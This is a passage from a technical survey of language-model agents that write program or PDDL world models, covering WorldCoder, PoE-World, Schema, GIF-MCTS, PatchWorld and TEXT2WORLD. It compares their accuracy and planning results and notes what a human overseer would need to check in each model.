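
| Environment | WorldCoder | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Learned a model from its first 50 actions | Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps for levels with two boxes; ReAct solved 15% of basic levels |
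| Minigrid, box behind a locked door | Learned a correct model within 100 actions | PPO failed after 300 million actions; WorldCoder without φ₂ also failed |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | Usually solved the task in the first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps | WorldCoder without φ₂ earned no reward |

WorldCoder needed far fewer actions than the neural networks, but GPT-4 had prior knowledge of Sokoban, while the networks were trained from scratch. To test whether GPT-4's memory of the game explained the result, Tang and colleagues added a pair of teleporters that stop working while a box blocks them. WorldCoder learned this rule too and used the teleporters to finish levels faster. It could not solve levels with five or more boxes, and Tang and colleagues attribute this failure to the planner.

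Optimism made little difference in Sokoban, where rewards are frequent enough to find by acting randomly. In Minigrid it also helped the agent follow new instructions. Asking GPT-4 for a new reward function whenever the goal changed, and using it without checking it, worked surprisingly badly. The optimism constraint, φ₂, serves partly as a debugging test because it exposes reward functions under which the agent could never succeed.

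In AlfWorld, the agent learned rules such as the need to open a fridge before cooling something in it. These tasks are long, so Tang and colleagues added a planning aid that favours actions whose descriptions share words with the goal. Their paper presents a program of more than 250 lines as an adequate model of this environment. The program contains a complete function for heating an object in a microwave, but nothing else in the program calls it. The "heat" action calls an empty function instead, so the program returns no next state. The printed version may come from a run that didn't need heating, but a reader who skimmed the function names would probably still conclude that the agent could plan to heat an egg.

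WorldCoder assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also needs someone to supply the objects and their properties, and its planner has to search through individual moves. Its successors address these limits differently, and each successor changes what an overseer would have to read.

### Abstract operators above a learned program

A plan in a grid game can take dozens of key presses, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by searching at two levels. Its agent, TheoryCoder, starts with PDDL operators for broad actions such as "move to". As the agent plays, a language model writes a Python transition model that predicts the effect of each key press.

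Fast Downward first finds a plan of broad actions. A breadth-first search then uses the Python model to find the key presses that carry out each one. If the Python model turns out to be wrong, the agent tries an exploratory part of the plan and sends the recorded transitions to the language model. It labels them with the broad action it was attempting, which gives the language model a clue about which part of the code to change. In *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes words together to change the rules, one such label is "form_rule rock is flag".

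Ahmed and colleagues report that TheoryCoder solved more levels of *Baba Is You* than language models that planned directly, and learned from less experience. But the researchers wrote the operators by hand, so the agent learned only the lower level of its world model. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) introduces TheoryCoder-2, in which a language model also writes the abstractions from experience. In games that included versions of Sokoban, it needed less experience than WorldCoder.

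An overseer of TheoryCoder has to read both the operators and the Python model. The operators are short and the agent can use them in many games, so they conveniently summarize what it is trying to do, but they don't specify how it will do it. A plan to "move to" the box could cross lava if the Python model treated lava as ordinary floor, and an overseer who read only the operators would see nothing wrong. In TheoryCoder, a person at least chose what the operators mean. In TheoryCoder-2, the language model produces both levels, so an overseer has to check each of them and whether they agree.

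### Many small rules with weights

Most of the environments described so far are grids in which little happens at once. In an Atari game, several objects may move at the same time, and chance may decide where they go. Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replace the single program with many short ones that a language model writes. Each is an "expert" on some part of the game, and its prediction takes the form of probabilities. The model multiplies the predictions together, with a weight for each expert:

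p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p₁(s′ | s, a)^w₁ × p₂(s′ | s, a)^w₂ × …

The language model writes the first experts from a demonstration of less than a minute, and the agent refines them as it plays. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the agent on Pong and on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game with ladders, ropes and moving skulls. They report that it planned efficiently and coped with new levels.

This format is harder to read than it looks, because a rule's effect depends on its weight. Suppose a skull can go left or right. One expert encodes the rule that the skull keeps going and gives "right" a probability of 0.8. Another encodes the rule that it turns at a wall and gives "right" 0.1. With weights of 1 and 0.5 respectively, the combined probability of "right" is 57%. Raising the second weight to 2 cuts this to 5%, although neither program has changed. An overseer can understand each program in seconds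 but still has to run the model to know what it predicts.

A later comparison was unfavourable to PoE-World. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write one complete program for the game, then measured how often each system predicted the player's exact pixel position after the agent held its chosen action for eight frames. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, PoE-World was right 0.3% of the time and Mind-Studio's program 48.7%. Mind-Studio also had a file describing the layout of the maze, and the test used a language model as planner because PoE-World's own planner didn't finish within the time limit. PoE-World did better than Mind-Studio in one of the other tests, on randomly played games of *Alien*. The comparison suggests that PoE-World's success in its own tests may not carry over to a different set-up, but it doesn't show that one program is always better than many.

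Randomness raises another difficulty, since an agent in a hostile world may get few chances to learn. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes OneLife, which has to learn the rules from one episode, without goals or rewards. The test environment, Crafter-OO, is based on the survival game Crafter. Like PDDL actions, OneLife's rules have preconditions and effects, but they can also describe events that the agent didn't cause. For example, a rule may give a nearby zombie a 60% chance of moving up and a 20% chance of moving left. The agent combines the rules using parameters fitted to the transitions it has seen. The resulting model was better than PoE-World's at ranking the true next state among alternatives for 16 of the 23 game mechanics tested.

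OneLife has no reward to be optimistic about, so it avoids the imaginary rewards that optimism can produce in WorldCoder. But its rules give probabilities, and an overseer can't refute such a rule with one counterexample. If the zombie moves left, a rule that gave this a 20% chance may still be right. Checking the rule takes many observations of similar situations, and one life may not provide them.

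### Working out what the objects are

WorldCoder's code can check whether a door is locked because the agent has already been told which object is a door. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, doesn't label objects for the agent. The agent sees each state as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. It has up to seven actions but doesn't know what they do, what the shapes represent or how to win. Each of the 25 public games has six to ten levels of increasing difficulty. An agent's score, called relative human action efficiency (RHAE), depends on the levels it completes and the number of actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time, with the human baseline set at 100%.

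OPINE-World, an agent from 2026, keeps a record of provisional objects, incomplete explanations and unexplained interactions. It assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and uses them to decide what to explore and how to revise its program. A new observation can therefore change what the agent treats as an object as well as how it predicts objects will behave. Its developers report that it raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 from 1.5% to 78.4%.

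In Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, the language model has more freedom. Schema is a harness, meaning the software through which a language model observes and acts. The model writes a program P that typically has two parts: code that turns the picture into objects with properties, and rules for how actions change them. The harness calls it through one interface:

(predicted next observation, new internal state) = P(internal state, observation, action)

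The internal state lets the program keep track of things that are no longer visible. The harness can replay the whole history through the program and list every wrong prediction. The language model can also choose a target and have a search algorithm look for a route to it inside the program. The target may be winning the level or reaching a situation that would test an uncertain rule. Schema can explore without a rule like φ₂ because the language model decides which experiments are worthwhile.

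Before each action, the harness records what the program predicts. If the result differs, the harness cancels the rest of the plan and reports the difference to the language model. In one level, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue when it touched a marker. The language model could then add a rule for the marker before continuing.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which also allow a language model to keep notes and run programs. These are the scores on the 25 public games:

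| Language model | Coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

With Claude Fable 5, Schema won all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema, so Schema's advantage fell from eight games to two.

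Claude Opus 4.8's score of 45.4% in a coding tool is a useful comparison for OPINE-World's result. If the settings were comparable, letting the model take notes and run code would account for much of the rise from 1.5%. All of Schema's ARC-AGI-3 scores also come from public games, which developers can study while building a harness.

An overseer who reads a Schema program has to check what its object names refer to as well as its rules. WorldCoder gets labels such as "key" from the environment, but in Schema "key" is the language model's own name for a patch of coloured cells. A sensible rule about keys is of little use if the code attaches the name to the wrong patch. An overseer who reads only OPINE-World's program would miss the uncertainty and rival explanations that also guide its exploration.

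The program may also have less influence on the agent's actions than in WorldCoder, where the planner chooses every action except the random ones. Schema's language model can write a sequence of actions without a search, and it can act while the program still contradicts some of the history. At the end of one game, a mirror puzzle called AR25, the program reproduced 99.6% of the recorded transitions, so the agent finished playing with a model known to be wrong in places.

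## Writing a simulator program from rules and recorded play

WorldCoder and its successors write their programs while they act, so their early moves are based on guesses. If someone has already described the environment and recorded some play, a language model can finish the program before the agent makes its first move. But the model can't try an action to settle a doubtful rule, so it has to rely on its own knowledge for anything missing from both the description and the record.

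Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, using a method called GIF-MCTS. For most environments, they supplied an English description and ten recorded episodes: five of random play and five of fairly good play. The language model had to write a `step` function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over.

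Speed is one reason to want such a function. In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, GPT-4 Turbo itself took 2.2 seconds to predict one step, while the program took 0.00005 seconds. All of GPT-4 Turbo's predictions in this small test were wrong.

### A search tree of programs

GIF-MCTS scores a program by replaying the *N* recorded transitions through it:

A = (1/N) · Σ ⅓ · ([next state correct] + [reward correct] + [end of episode correct])

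Each bracket is 1 if the prediction matches the record and 0 if it doesn't.

The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game playing, with programs as the nodes and requests to the language model as the moves.

| Move | What the language model receives | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The opening lines of a program | The rest of the program |
| Improve | A complete program and a transition that it predicts wrongly | An explanation of the mistake and a new version |
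| Fix | A program that crashes and the error message | An explanation of the bug and a new version |

Each node stores a program's opening lines, which later "generate" moves keep, and a provisional ending, which lets the program run and be scored. A new node keeps two more lines than its parent. The search can therefore try several continuations of a promising beginning or restart from the root, whereas WorldCoder's method only repairs complete programs.

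To decide where to go next, the search picks the move with the highest value of

v + C · √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here *v* is the estimated value of the move, based on the scores of programs it has led to, and *N* is now the number of visits to the parent node. The count *n* is how often the search has already made the same type of move from this parent, whereas the usual formula counts visits to one particular child. Every "generate" or "improve" move makes another of its kind available, so with the usual count the tree could keep adding children to the same node. Dainese and colleagues set *C* to 0.1. After ten visits, the second term adds 0.107 for a type of move tried once and 0.048 for one tried nine times, so it affects the choice only between moves of similar value. For untried moves, the search estimates *v* from earlier moves of the same type.

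A program that crashes scores zero, even if its only fault is a typo. The search gives it a temporary value of 0.99, which makes an attempt to fix it almost certain. The value falls with each failed fix and reaches zero after three.

Fixing crashes mattered most. In a single run with Llama 3, a language model from Meta, removing the "fix" move cut the planning score on the easier environments from 0.83 to 0.55, while removing "improve" cut it only to 0.79. "Improve" made up 45% of Llama 3's moves in those environments but under a fifth of the moves that led to the best programs. GPT-4 Turbo reached its best programs there through "generate" alone. These models seem to have been better at starting again than at working out which rule had caused a wrong prediction.

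### Accuracy and planning on eighteen environments

The team assembled a benchmark of 18 environments from Gymnasium, a standard library for reinforcement learning. Six have discrete actions, such as steering a taxi round a grid or asking for another card in blackjack. The other twelve have continuous actions and are mostly simulated robots, where the agent sets the force at each joint. The team measured planning by a normalised return:

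R = (return with the written program − return of random play) / (return with the true environment − return of random play)

A score of 0 means that planning with the program was no better than acting at random, and 1 means that it was as good as planning with the true environment.

| Language model and number of calls | Search method | Discrete: accuracy | Discrete: return | Continuous: accuracy | Continuous: return |
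|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | GIF-MCTS | 84% | 0.76 | 35% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | WorldCoder's | 79% | 0.60 | 32% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | GIF-MCTS | 91% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | WorldCoder's | 87% | 0.79 | 24% | 0.20 |

For the WorldCoder rows, the team ran its own version of WorldCoder's program search on the same records, without any exploration. With GPT-4 Turbo and discrete actions, the difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error.

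The accuracies for continuous actions overstate how well the programs predict. With both language models, GIF-MCTS scored exactly 33% on two of the robots, a swimmer and a running "cheetah". A program could get that score by always predicting that the episode continues and getting everything else wrong. The real environments rely on a physics simulator, which the written programs could not call. GPT-4 Turbo's program for a humanoid robot, whose state has 376 numbers, was 68 lines long.

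Even so, planning sometimes worked well despite low accuracy. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, GPT-4 Turbo's program had an accuracy of 42% and a return of 0.88. A slightly wrong prediction lowers accuracy as much as a very wrong one, but it can still show a planner which way to move the arm.

In blackjack, however, the less accurate program had the higher return. GPT-4 Turbo's program from GIF-MCTS was 93% accurate and had a return of 0.41, while the program from WorldCoder's search was 79% accurate and had a return of 0.59. Each return is based on only ten episodes, so luck may explain the difference.

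A grid game called *Read to Fight Monsters* gives clearer evidence. The agent must learn from a manual which item defeats which monster. Dainese and colleagues simplified the game so that the manual never changed and the monsters didn't move. After ten calls to GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS had written a program that was 71% accurate, and planning with it earned a return of 0.31. After 50 calls, the accuracy was 100% and the return was 1.00. WorldCoder's search reached 64% accuracy with 50 calls, and planning with its program was no better than random play.

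The team's main explanation is that programs often mispredict the end of an episode, especially a successful one, because the record contains few examples. If one of 100 recorded transitions ends in success, a program that mispredicts only that transition's reward and ending is still 99.3% accurate, but a planner searching with it can't find a successful outcome.

A good description can make up for poor recorded play. In another test on the monster game, the team supplied ten episodes that all ended in failure. GPT-4 Turbo still wrote a program that correctly predicted the reward for winning, because the description mentioned it.

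### Adding opponents and dice

GIF-MCTS assumes that the environment is deterministic and fully visible, which rules out most card games. Lehrach and colleagues allow for chance by treating it as an extra player. The record of play includes this player's actions, such as rolling a six or dealing a king. Once the action is known, the next state is fixed, so a test can check it exactly.

The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the program from the written rules and five recorded games. A script turned each recorded transition into unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the program's next state, rewards, legal moves and what each player could see. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and rewrote the code. The system chose which version of the code to revise much as WorldCoder does, and stopped when every test passed or after 500 calls.

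The team used ten games, four of which they invented so that Gemini could not have memorised the code:

- a tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins
- a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, with generals, infantry and cavalry that move in unfamiliar ways
- Quadranto, in which two players hunt each other on a four-by-four grid and each can see only which quarter the other is in
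- Hand of War, a card game with 16 cards and hands of three

The larger tic-tac-toe is a weak test of whether Gemini can handle new rules because it is so similar to familiar games. The other three games are better tests.

Five of the ten games have no hidden information: ordinary tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon and the first two invented games. In four of these, the programs reproduced all 10,000 transitions from new games. In backgammon, they got 99.93% right. Gemini needed between 2 and 17 calls on average.

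### Guessing what the other player holds

The other five games have hidden information, so the planner is information set Monte Carlo tree search, which begins each round by guessing the hidden facts. Suppose a deck contains a jack, a queen and a king, and you hold the king. Some rounds give your opponent the queen and others the jack. The search pools the results because you can't tell the two situations apart when you choose your move.

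Gemini writes a function that guesses the hidden history of play. Each guess is a complete list of actions, including the deal and the opponent's moves. To test the function, a script runs the list through the simulator and checks that the player would have seen the same things and made the same moves as in the recorded play.

Passing this test shows that a guess is possible under the written program, but not how likely it is. If your opponent has just raised the bet, the queen may be more likely than the jack, but a function that picks each half the time would still pass. Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that knowing which states are possible is already very informative, since a player's observations usually rule out nearly all states.

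In the easier version of the experiment, called "open deck", the five recorded games include the hidden cards. These are the results on new games:

| Game | Transitions predicted correctly | Hidden histories consistent with what the player saw | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker (a six-card deck) | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadranto | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining over a set of items | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
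| Hand of War | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

Gin rummy was by far the hardest game. Players collect sets and runs of cards, and one of them can end the round by "knocking" when their leftover cards are worth few enough points. That player then declares each set or run in turn, the opponent adds their own leftover cards to them, and the score depends on the cards that remain. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this chain of procedures, which is hard to reconstruct from a few games. Random players probably don't often get a hand good enough to knock, so the recorded games may have included few examples of these steps.

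The "closed deck" version is closer to joining a game online, because the record contains only what one player saw and did. The team dropped the tests that compare the program's transitions with the true states, since the record doesn't include those states. They kept the check that a guessed history reproduces the player's observations, and added games of random moves to check that the program runs and finishes. A program can pass these tests and still be wrong about everything the player couldn't see, and the written rules are the main protection against that. On new games, the share of guessed histories consistent with the player's observations fell from 100% to 67% in bargaining and from 54% to 10% in gin rummy.

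### Estimating the value of a position

By default, the agent estimates the value of each new position from ten games of random moves. Lehrach and colleagues also had Gemini write value functions, which estimate the value directly. One value function for the bargaining game starts with half of what all the items are worth to the player. If the opponent's offer is worth more, the function uses the offer's value instead.

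The recorded play doesn't include values for unfinished positions, so the tests can only check that the value function returns a number and gives the right score at the end of a game. The team therefore generated several value functions, ran a tournament between agents that used them, and kept the winner's function. Value functions improved play only in bargaining and in the larger tic-tac-toe.

The tournament takes place inside the written program, so if a rule is wrong, the winner may be the function that best exploits the mistake. The team used similar contests to reject bad programs for the games with hidden information, with one of the candidate programs used in place of the real game.

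### Playing against a language model

Lehrach and colleagues, who published the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, report that their agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games. Gemini chose its own moves and had the same rules and recorded games. The agent played 100 games in each position, first and second. These are its results in the games that end in a win, a loss or a draw:

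| Game | Wins going first (by forfeit) | Wins going second (by forfeit) |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Chess-like game | 100 (92) | 100 (97) |
| Connect Four | 100 (2) | 100 (1) |
| Six-by-six tic-tac-toe | 89 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (0), the rest drawn | 0, all drawn |
| Quadranto | 91 (16) | 75 (0) |
| Hand of War | 35 (16) | 33 (0) |

Players forfeited if they attempted an illegal move or failed to produce a valid one in time, and they did not receive a list of legal moves. The results for backgammon and the chess-like game therefore mainly show that a program kept track of the legal moves much better than Gemini. That is useful, but listing the legal moves in Gemini's prompt might have helped it almost as much. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence that searching a written program leads to stronger play. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an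 old model, and a newer one might make fewer illegal moves and write better programs.

Of the three games scored in points, the agent won clearly at bargaining and had mixed results at Leduc poker, where the scores varied widely. It beat Gemini at gin rummy because Gemini forfeited nearly every game. Against the same planner with the true rules, the agent forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games. With the closed-deck programs, it lost heavily at gin rummy even to an opponent that played random legal moves, again mostly by forfeit.

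Gemini did better only in Hand of War. The agent forfeited 39 of the 62 games it lost going second. The agent did better with the closed-deck programs, winning 54 games going second and losing 25. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that Gemini was free to invent a simpler description of the state when it didn't have to match the recorded one.

The team's detailed results show that their agent lost 92 of 100 backgammon games going first and 93 going second, although they describe it as about as good as the planner with the true code in all the games without hidden information. The agent's program had passed every training test and was almost perfect on new transitions. Aguilar Martín disputes that accuracy on recorded random games can guarantee good play.

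The team also tried using the written program only to train a neural network, with PPO for ten million steps, and then let the network choose the moves. In games without hidden information, the network generally lost to the agent that searched. Such a network does not use the program during play, so an overseer could learn from the program what the network trained on, but not how it will move.

### Environments that consist of text

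Many language-model agents work in environments that return only text, such as a web shop or a simulated house. These environments provide no list of objects to predict, and the recorded sessions never include the hidden state. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write Python programs that simulate such environments, using recorded sessions and, optionally, a short description.

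A PatchWorld program keeps a working record of the state, called a belief. For example, the text may report that a drawer is closed without listing what is inside. When the agent considers opening it, one function updates the belief and another writes the text the agent should expect to see, perhaps including an apple. If the agent opens the drawer, a third function corrects the belief to match what the environment returns. The program holds one belief at a time, whereas the card-playing agent samples many possible histories.

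The prompt holds at most 60 recorded transitions. A script groups them by type of action and type of outcome so that the prompt includes both successes and failures. In the plate-and-cup example, it would include a failed attempt to lift the plate from under the cup and a successful attempt to lift an empty plate. If the prompt showed only successes, the language model would be unlikely to write the "exists" line.

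The program then goes through several rounds of repair. A checker replays sessions that the language model did not see when it wrote the first version, and sends the model up to 16 of the most serious errors. It accepts a new version only if the total error across the whole set of sessions falls, which prevents the model from fixing those cases at the expense of others.

Bai and colleagues tested the programs in seven environments. At each step, a language model proposed several actions, the program predicted the text that would follow each one, and the language model chose one. The table compares the programs with other sources of predictions. AlfWorld, the household environment that WorldCoder also used, was the hardest of the seven.

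| Source of predictions | Average success, seven environments | Success in AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 74.4% | 17.5% |
| The language model itself | 75.7% | 14.5% |
| PatchWorld program | 76.4% | 6.0% |
| PatchWorld program with a table of remembered text | 72.9% | 5.5% |

WorldCoder and the method of Lehrach and colleagues were not designed for text, but adapted versions reached 64.4% and 69.3%, respectively.

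PatchWorld's two-point lead over ReAct, which has no world model, depends on one environment, Maze, where success rose from 83.3% to 100%. The full data set has only 26 mazes, about a fifth of them in the test set, so the difference may be due to a single maze. Without Maze, ReAct averages 72.9% and PatchWorld 72.4%. The evidence that PatchWorld saves computation is stronger. When the language model made the predictions itself, it used about 64,000 tokens per task on them, while PatchWorld's program used none.

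The last row of the table shows that more accurate predictions can be less useful. In that version, the program searches recorded text for the current situation and, if it finds a match, returns what followed. This raised the overlap between predicted and actual wording from 0.57 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, but average success fell by 3.5 points. Bai and colleagues explain that choosing an action depends on how the predicted outcomes differ, so getting the wording they share right doesn't help.

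An agent can also do worse with a poor program than with none. Without the step that selects contrasting successes and failures, the version with remembered text averaged 60.0% success, down from 72.9% and well below the 74.4% that the agent achieved without predictions. In AlfWorld, the agent succeeded about three times as often without a program as with the complete system.

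## How often the written models differ from a correct one

A poor world model can be worse than none, and how often language models write one depends heavily on the test. In one 2025 experiment, 88% of the planning domains that a language model wrote would run, but the researchers judged only 24% to be correct.

### From parsing to plan transfer

The weakest test is whether a domain parses, meaning that a program can read it as PDDL. A slightly stronger test is whether it runs, meaning that a planner accepts it and perhaps finds a plan. Neither test compares the domain with the environment, so the plate-and-cup domain passes both even without its "exists" line.

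A stronger test compares the parts of the domain with a reference model, a hand-made model of the same environment that the researchers treat as correct. Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, define an "action reconstruction error" for this purpose:

ARE(a, a′) = |pre(a) △ pre(a′)| + |add(a) △ add(a′)| + |del(a) △ del(a′)|

The symbol △ picks out the facts that appear in only one of the two sets, so the formula counts every missing or extra precondition and effect. The team warns that this count is a poor measure of quality. In the plate and cup example, leaving out the "exists" line gives an error of 1. Adding a rule that the robot can put something down only if its hand is not empty gives the same error but changes nothing, because the hand is never empty when the robot is holding something.

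The team therefore prefers to test whether plans transfer. It counts the domains as equivalent only if VAL finds that every tested plan from the reference works in the generated domain and every tested plan from the generated domain works in the reference. The 2026 study of feedback and landmarks, which Oswald also led, later scored this two-way comparison as a percentage instead of as pass or fail.

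The test is a heuristic because it can prove only that two domains differ, which it does when a plan fails to transfer. If every plan transfers, the domains may still differ on a problem or plan that nobody tried. The 2024 study used two simple problems per domain and the 100 shortest plans for each. Suppose both problems start with the cup and plate side by side. The robot can only put things down on the table, so nothing will ever stand on the plate, and the domain without the "exists" line allows the same plans as the correct one. Detecting the missing line requires a problem that starts with the cup on the plate, however many plans are tested.

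A failed test doesn't show whether the generated domain or the reference is better. If the generated domain correctly allowed the robot to carry a plate with a cup on it, as waiters do, it would still fail the test if the reference forbade this.

Two papers from 2026 use different tests. *PDDLCoder* (2026) checks only whether the resulting plans work. Its English descriptions leave out the predicates, so several encodings can be right, and the paper does not claim that a generated domain is equivalent to the original. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports planner success and agreement between plans in thirteen domains, and finds that planner feedback improves both.

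*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* checks problem files in two separate steps. While running, the system accepts a file if it parses, fits the domain, leads to a valid plan and satisfies a language model acting as critic. The researchers then compare the accepted files with reference files, ignoring differences in names. This second step is only possible on a benchmark, since a real user has no reference file.

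### Writing one action at a time

The 2024 study asked language models to write single actions, which is easier than writing a whole domain. Each prompt contained the domain's predicates with English definitions, three example actions from other domains and a description of the action to write. The team then put the language model's action into the otherwise correct domain. They tested StarCoder, which specialises in code, and six versions of Meta's Llama 2 on nine domains with two to six actions each.

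The results fall into four classes. These are the figures for the best model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without chat training:

| Result class | What it means | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | The action doesn't parse | 0.3% |
| Semantic error | It parses but doesn't fit the domain, for example because a predicate has too many arguments | 5.6% |
| Different domain | It fits the domain, but the plan-transfer test fails | 69.2% |
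| Heuristically equivalent domain | All the tested plans transfer in both directions | 24.8% |

About 94% of the outputs were valid PDDL, and roughly a quarter of all outputs appeared equivalent to the original domains in the test. That share was only 5% with 7 billion parameters and 8% with 13 billion.

The "different domain" class includes mistakes with different consequences. In 43.6% of all outputs, the planner found no plan, which an agent would notice at once. In 13.6%, a plan from the reference domain didn't work in the new one, which suggests that a rule was too strict. In the remaining 12.0%, the planner found a plan in the new domain that failed in the reference. An agent would get no warning of this last kind of mistake, such as the missing "exists" line, until it acted.

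The team also tested three versions of the action descriptions. The basic version gave the action's name, its parameters and one line about what it does. The second added the preconditions that the action makes false, which the team expected to matter most, and the third instead added the same number of preconditions and effects chosen at random. The extra information made little difference to the Llama models but improved StarCoder's results by around 10%.

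Getting a whole domain right would have been harder than getting one action right. If a model had a 25% chance of getting each action right, independently of the others, it would get all four actions of Blocksworld right 0.4% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, but a model can't get a whole domain right more often than the action it gets right least often. Llama 2 is also long out of date.

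### Scoring the parts of whole domains

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, had 16 language models write complete domains. They collected 1,801 PDDL files from public sources and reduced them to 103 good, distinct domains, using two as worked examples and the other 101 as the test. Computer science graduates described the predicates and actions in English but left out the preconditions and effects so that the models would have to infer them.

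The benchmark was also meant to reduce contamination. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening words of each domain and asked it to continue, on average 4% of its output matched the original, compared with 47% for the domains in earlier studies.

The score for each kind of component is an F1. The correct "pick up" action for the plate and cup has two preconditions. A version without the "exists" line has only one of them and nothing wrong, which gives an F1 of 0.67. These are the results for two of the stronger models, on the first attempt and after up to three rounds of correction based on syntax error messages:

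| Measure | GPT-4o, first attempt | GPT-4o, corrected | DeepSeek-R1, first attempt | DeepSeek-R1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain runs | 60.4% | 75.2% | 72.3% | 89.1% |
| Predicates (F1) | 59.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 86.7 |
| Parameters (F1) | 56.5 | 68.1 | 64.0 | 76.3 |
| Preconditions (F1) | 49.3 | 56.4 | 57.6 | 65.0 |
| Effects (F1) | 47.8 | 56.7 | 58.8 | 67.3 |

A domain that doesn't run appears to score zero for every component, so the F1 scores combine failures to run with errors in the rules. Dividing by the share that ran roughly separates the two. By this estimate, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 80 for preconditions on the domains that ran at the first attempt, but only about 44 on the further 17% that ran after correction. The domains with bad syntax apparently had much worse rules as well, and a parser accepts both groups once the syntax is fixed.

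Textual similarity is even less informative. The domains written by Llama 3.1 70B were on average 83.6% similar to the originals, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 84.3%, but none of Llama's domains ran.

The team examined by hand the mistakes of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had seen the two worked examples. After the corrections, 24 of its 101 domains were correct, 65 ran but contained at least one error of meaning, and 12 didn't run. Yet its F1 scores were 71 for preconditions and 73 for effects. A typical domain has several actions with several conditions each, so a model can get most conditions right and still rarely produce a domain without a mistake.

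Hu and colleagues classified 91 errors of meaning:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Something necessary is missing or wrong, nearly always a precondition or an effect | 58% |
| Superfluous preconditions or effects | 18% |
| Direct contradiction of the description | 14% |
| Different wording with the same meaning | 10% |

The last row suggests that a few of the 65 faulty domains may have been acceptable.

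Part of the difficulty came from the descriptions. When GPT-4o received descriptions that included the preconditions and effects, the same share of its domains ran at the first attempt, but its score for preconditions rose from 49.3 to 55.3. Dividing these scores by the share that ran gives a rise from roughly 82 to 92 among the domains that ran.

### Descriptions that leave things unsaid

A person who describes a kitchen to a robot won't list preconditions. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, tested how much this matters by writing descriptions at up to three levels of naturalness. The most templated ones translate the PDDL almost line by line, while the natural ones read like something a user might say. The language model had to write both the domain and the problem file.

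They counted how many problems were "solvable", meaning that the planner found a plan, and how many plans were correct, meaning that they also worked in the reference domain. Each cell gives these two numbers out of 100 problems:

| Language model | Blocksworld, templated | Blocksworld, natural | Logistics, templated | Logistics, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 / 89 | 64 / 60 | 33 / 13 | 20 / 2 |
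| o3-mini | 94 / 94 | 79 / 68 | 55 / 47 | 43 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 / 84 | 83 / 81 | 64 / 64 | 51 / 9 |

With templated descriptions, DeepSeek-R1's PDDL never led to a wrong plan in either domain. With natural descriptions of Logistics, the planner found 51 plans, 42 of them wrong. Finding a plan was therefore much stronger evidence of a correct model in the first setting than in the second. In Barman, a more complex domain about mixing cocktails, no language model got more than two problems right, even with templated descriptions.

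Huang and Zhang then examined 20 failures for each of several models. Every failure by Llama 3.1 70B included a syntax error. GPT-4o seldom made syntax errors, but in natural Logistics all 20 failures had mistakes in the domain and 19 also had mistakes in the problem file. It omitted a predicate in 19 cases, wrote a wrong precondition in 17 and wrote a wrong effect in nine. In natural Blocksworld, its mistakes were mostly in the problem file, usually wrong facts in the initial state or goal.

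In Blocksworld, models often omitted the predicate "clear", which marks a block with nothing on top. The natural descriptions never mention it, because people can see that a block at the top of a stack is free to move. The omission is much like the missing "exists" line, and it appears when the description relies on common sense.

The team also replaced every name in Blocksworld with an unrelated word, so that picking up a block became "attack". GPT-4o still solved 70 of the 100 problems through PDDL but none when it wrote the plans itself. Because the descriptions spelled out every rule, this shows that GPT-4o could translate unfamiliar rules, not that it could work them out.

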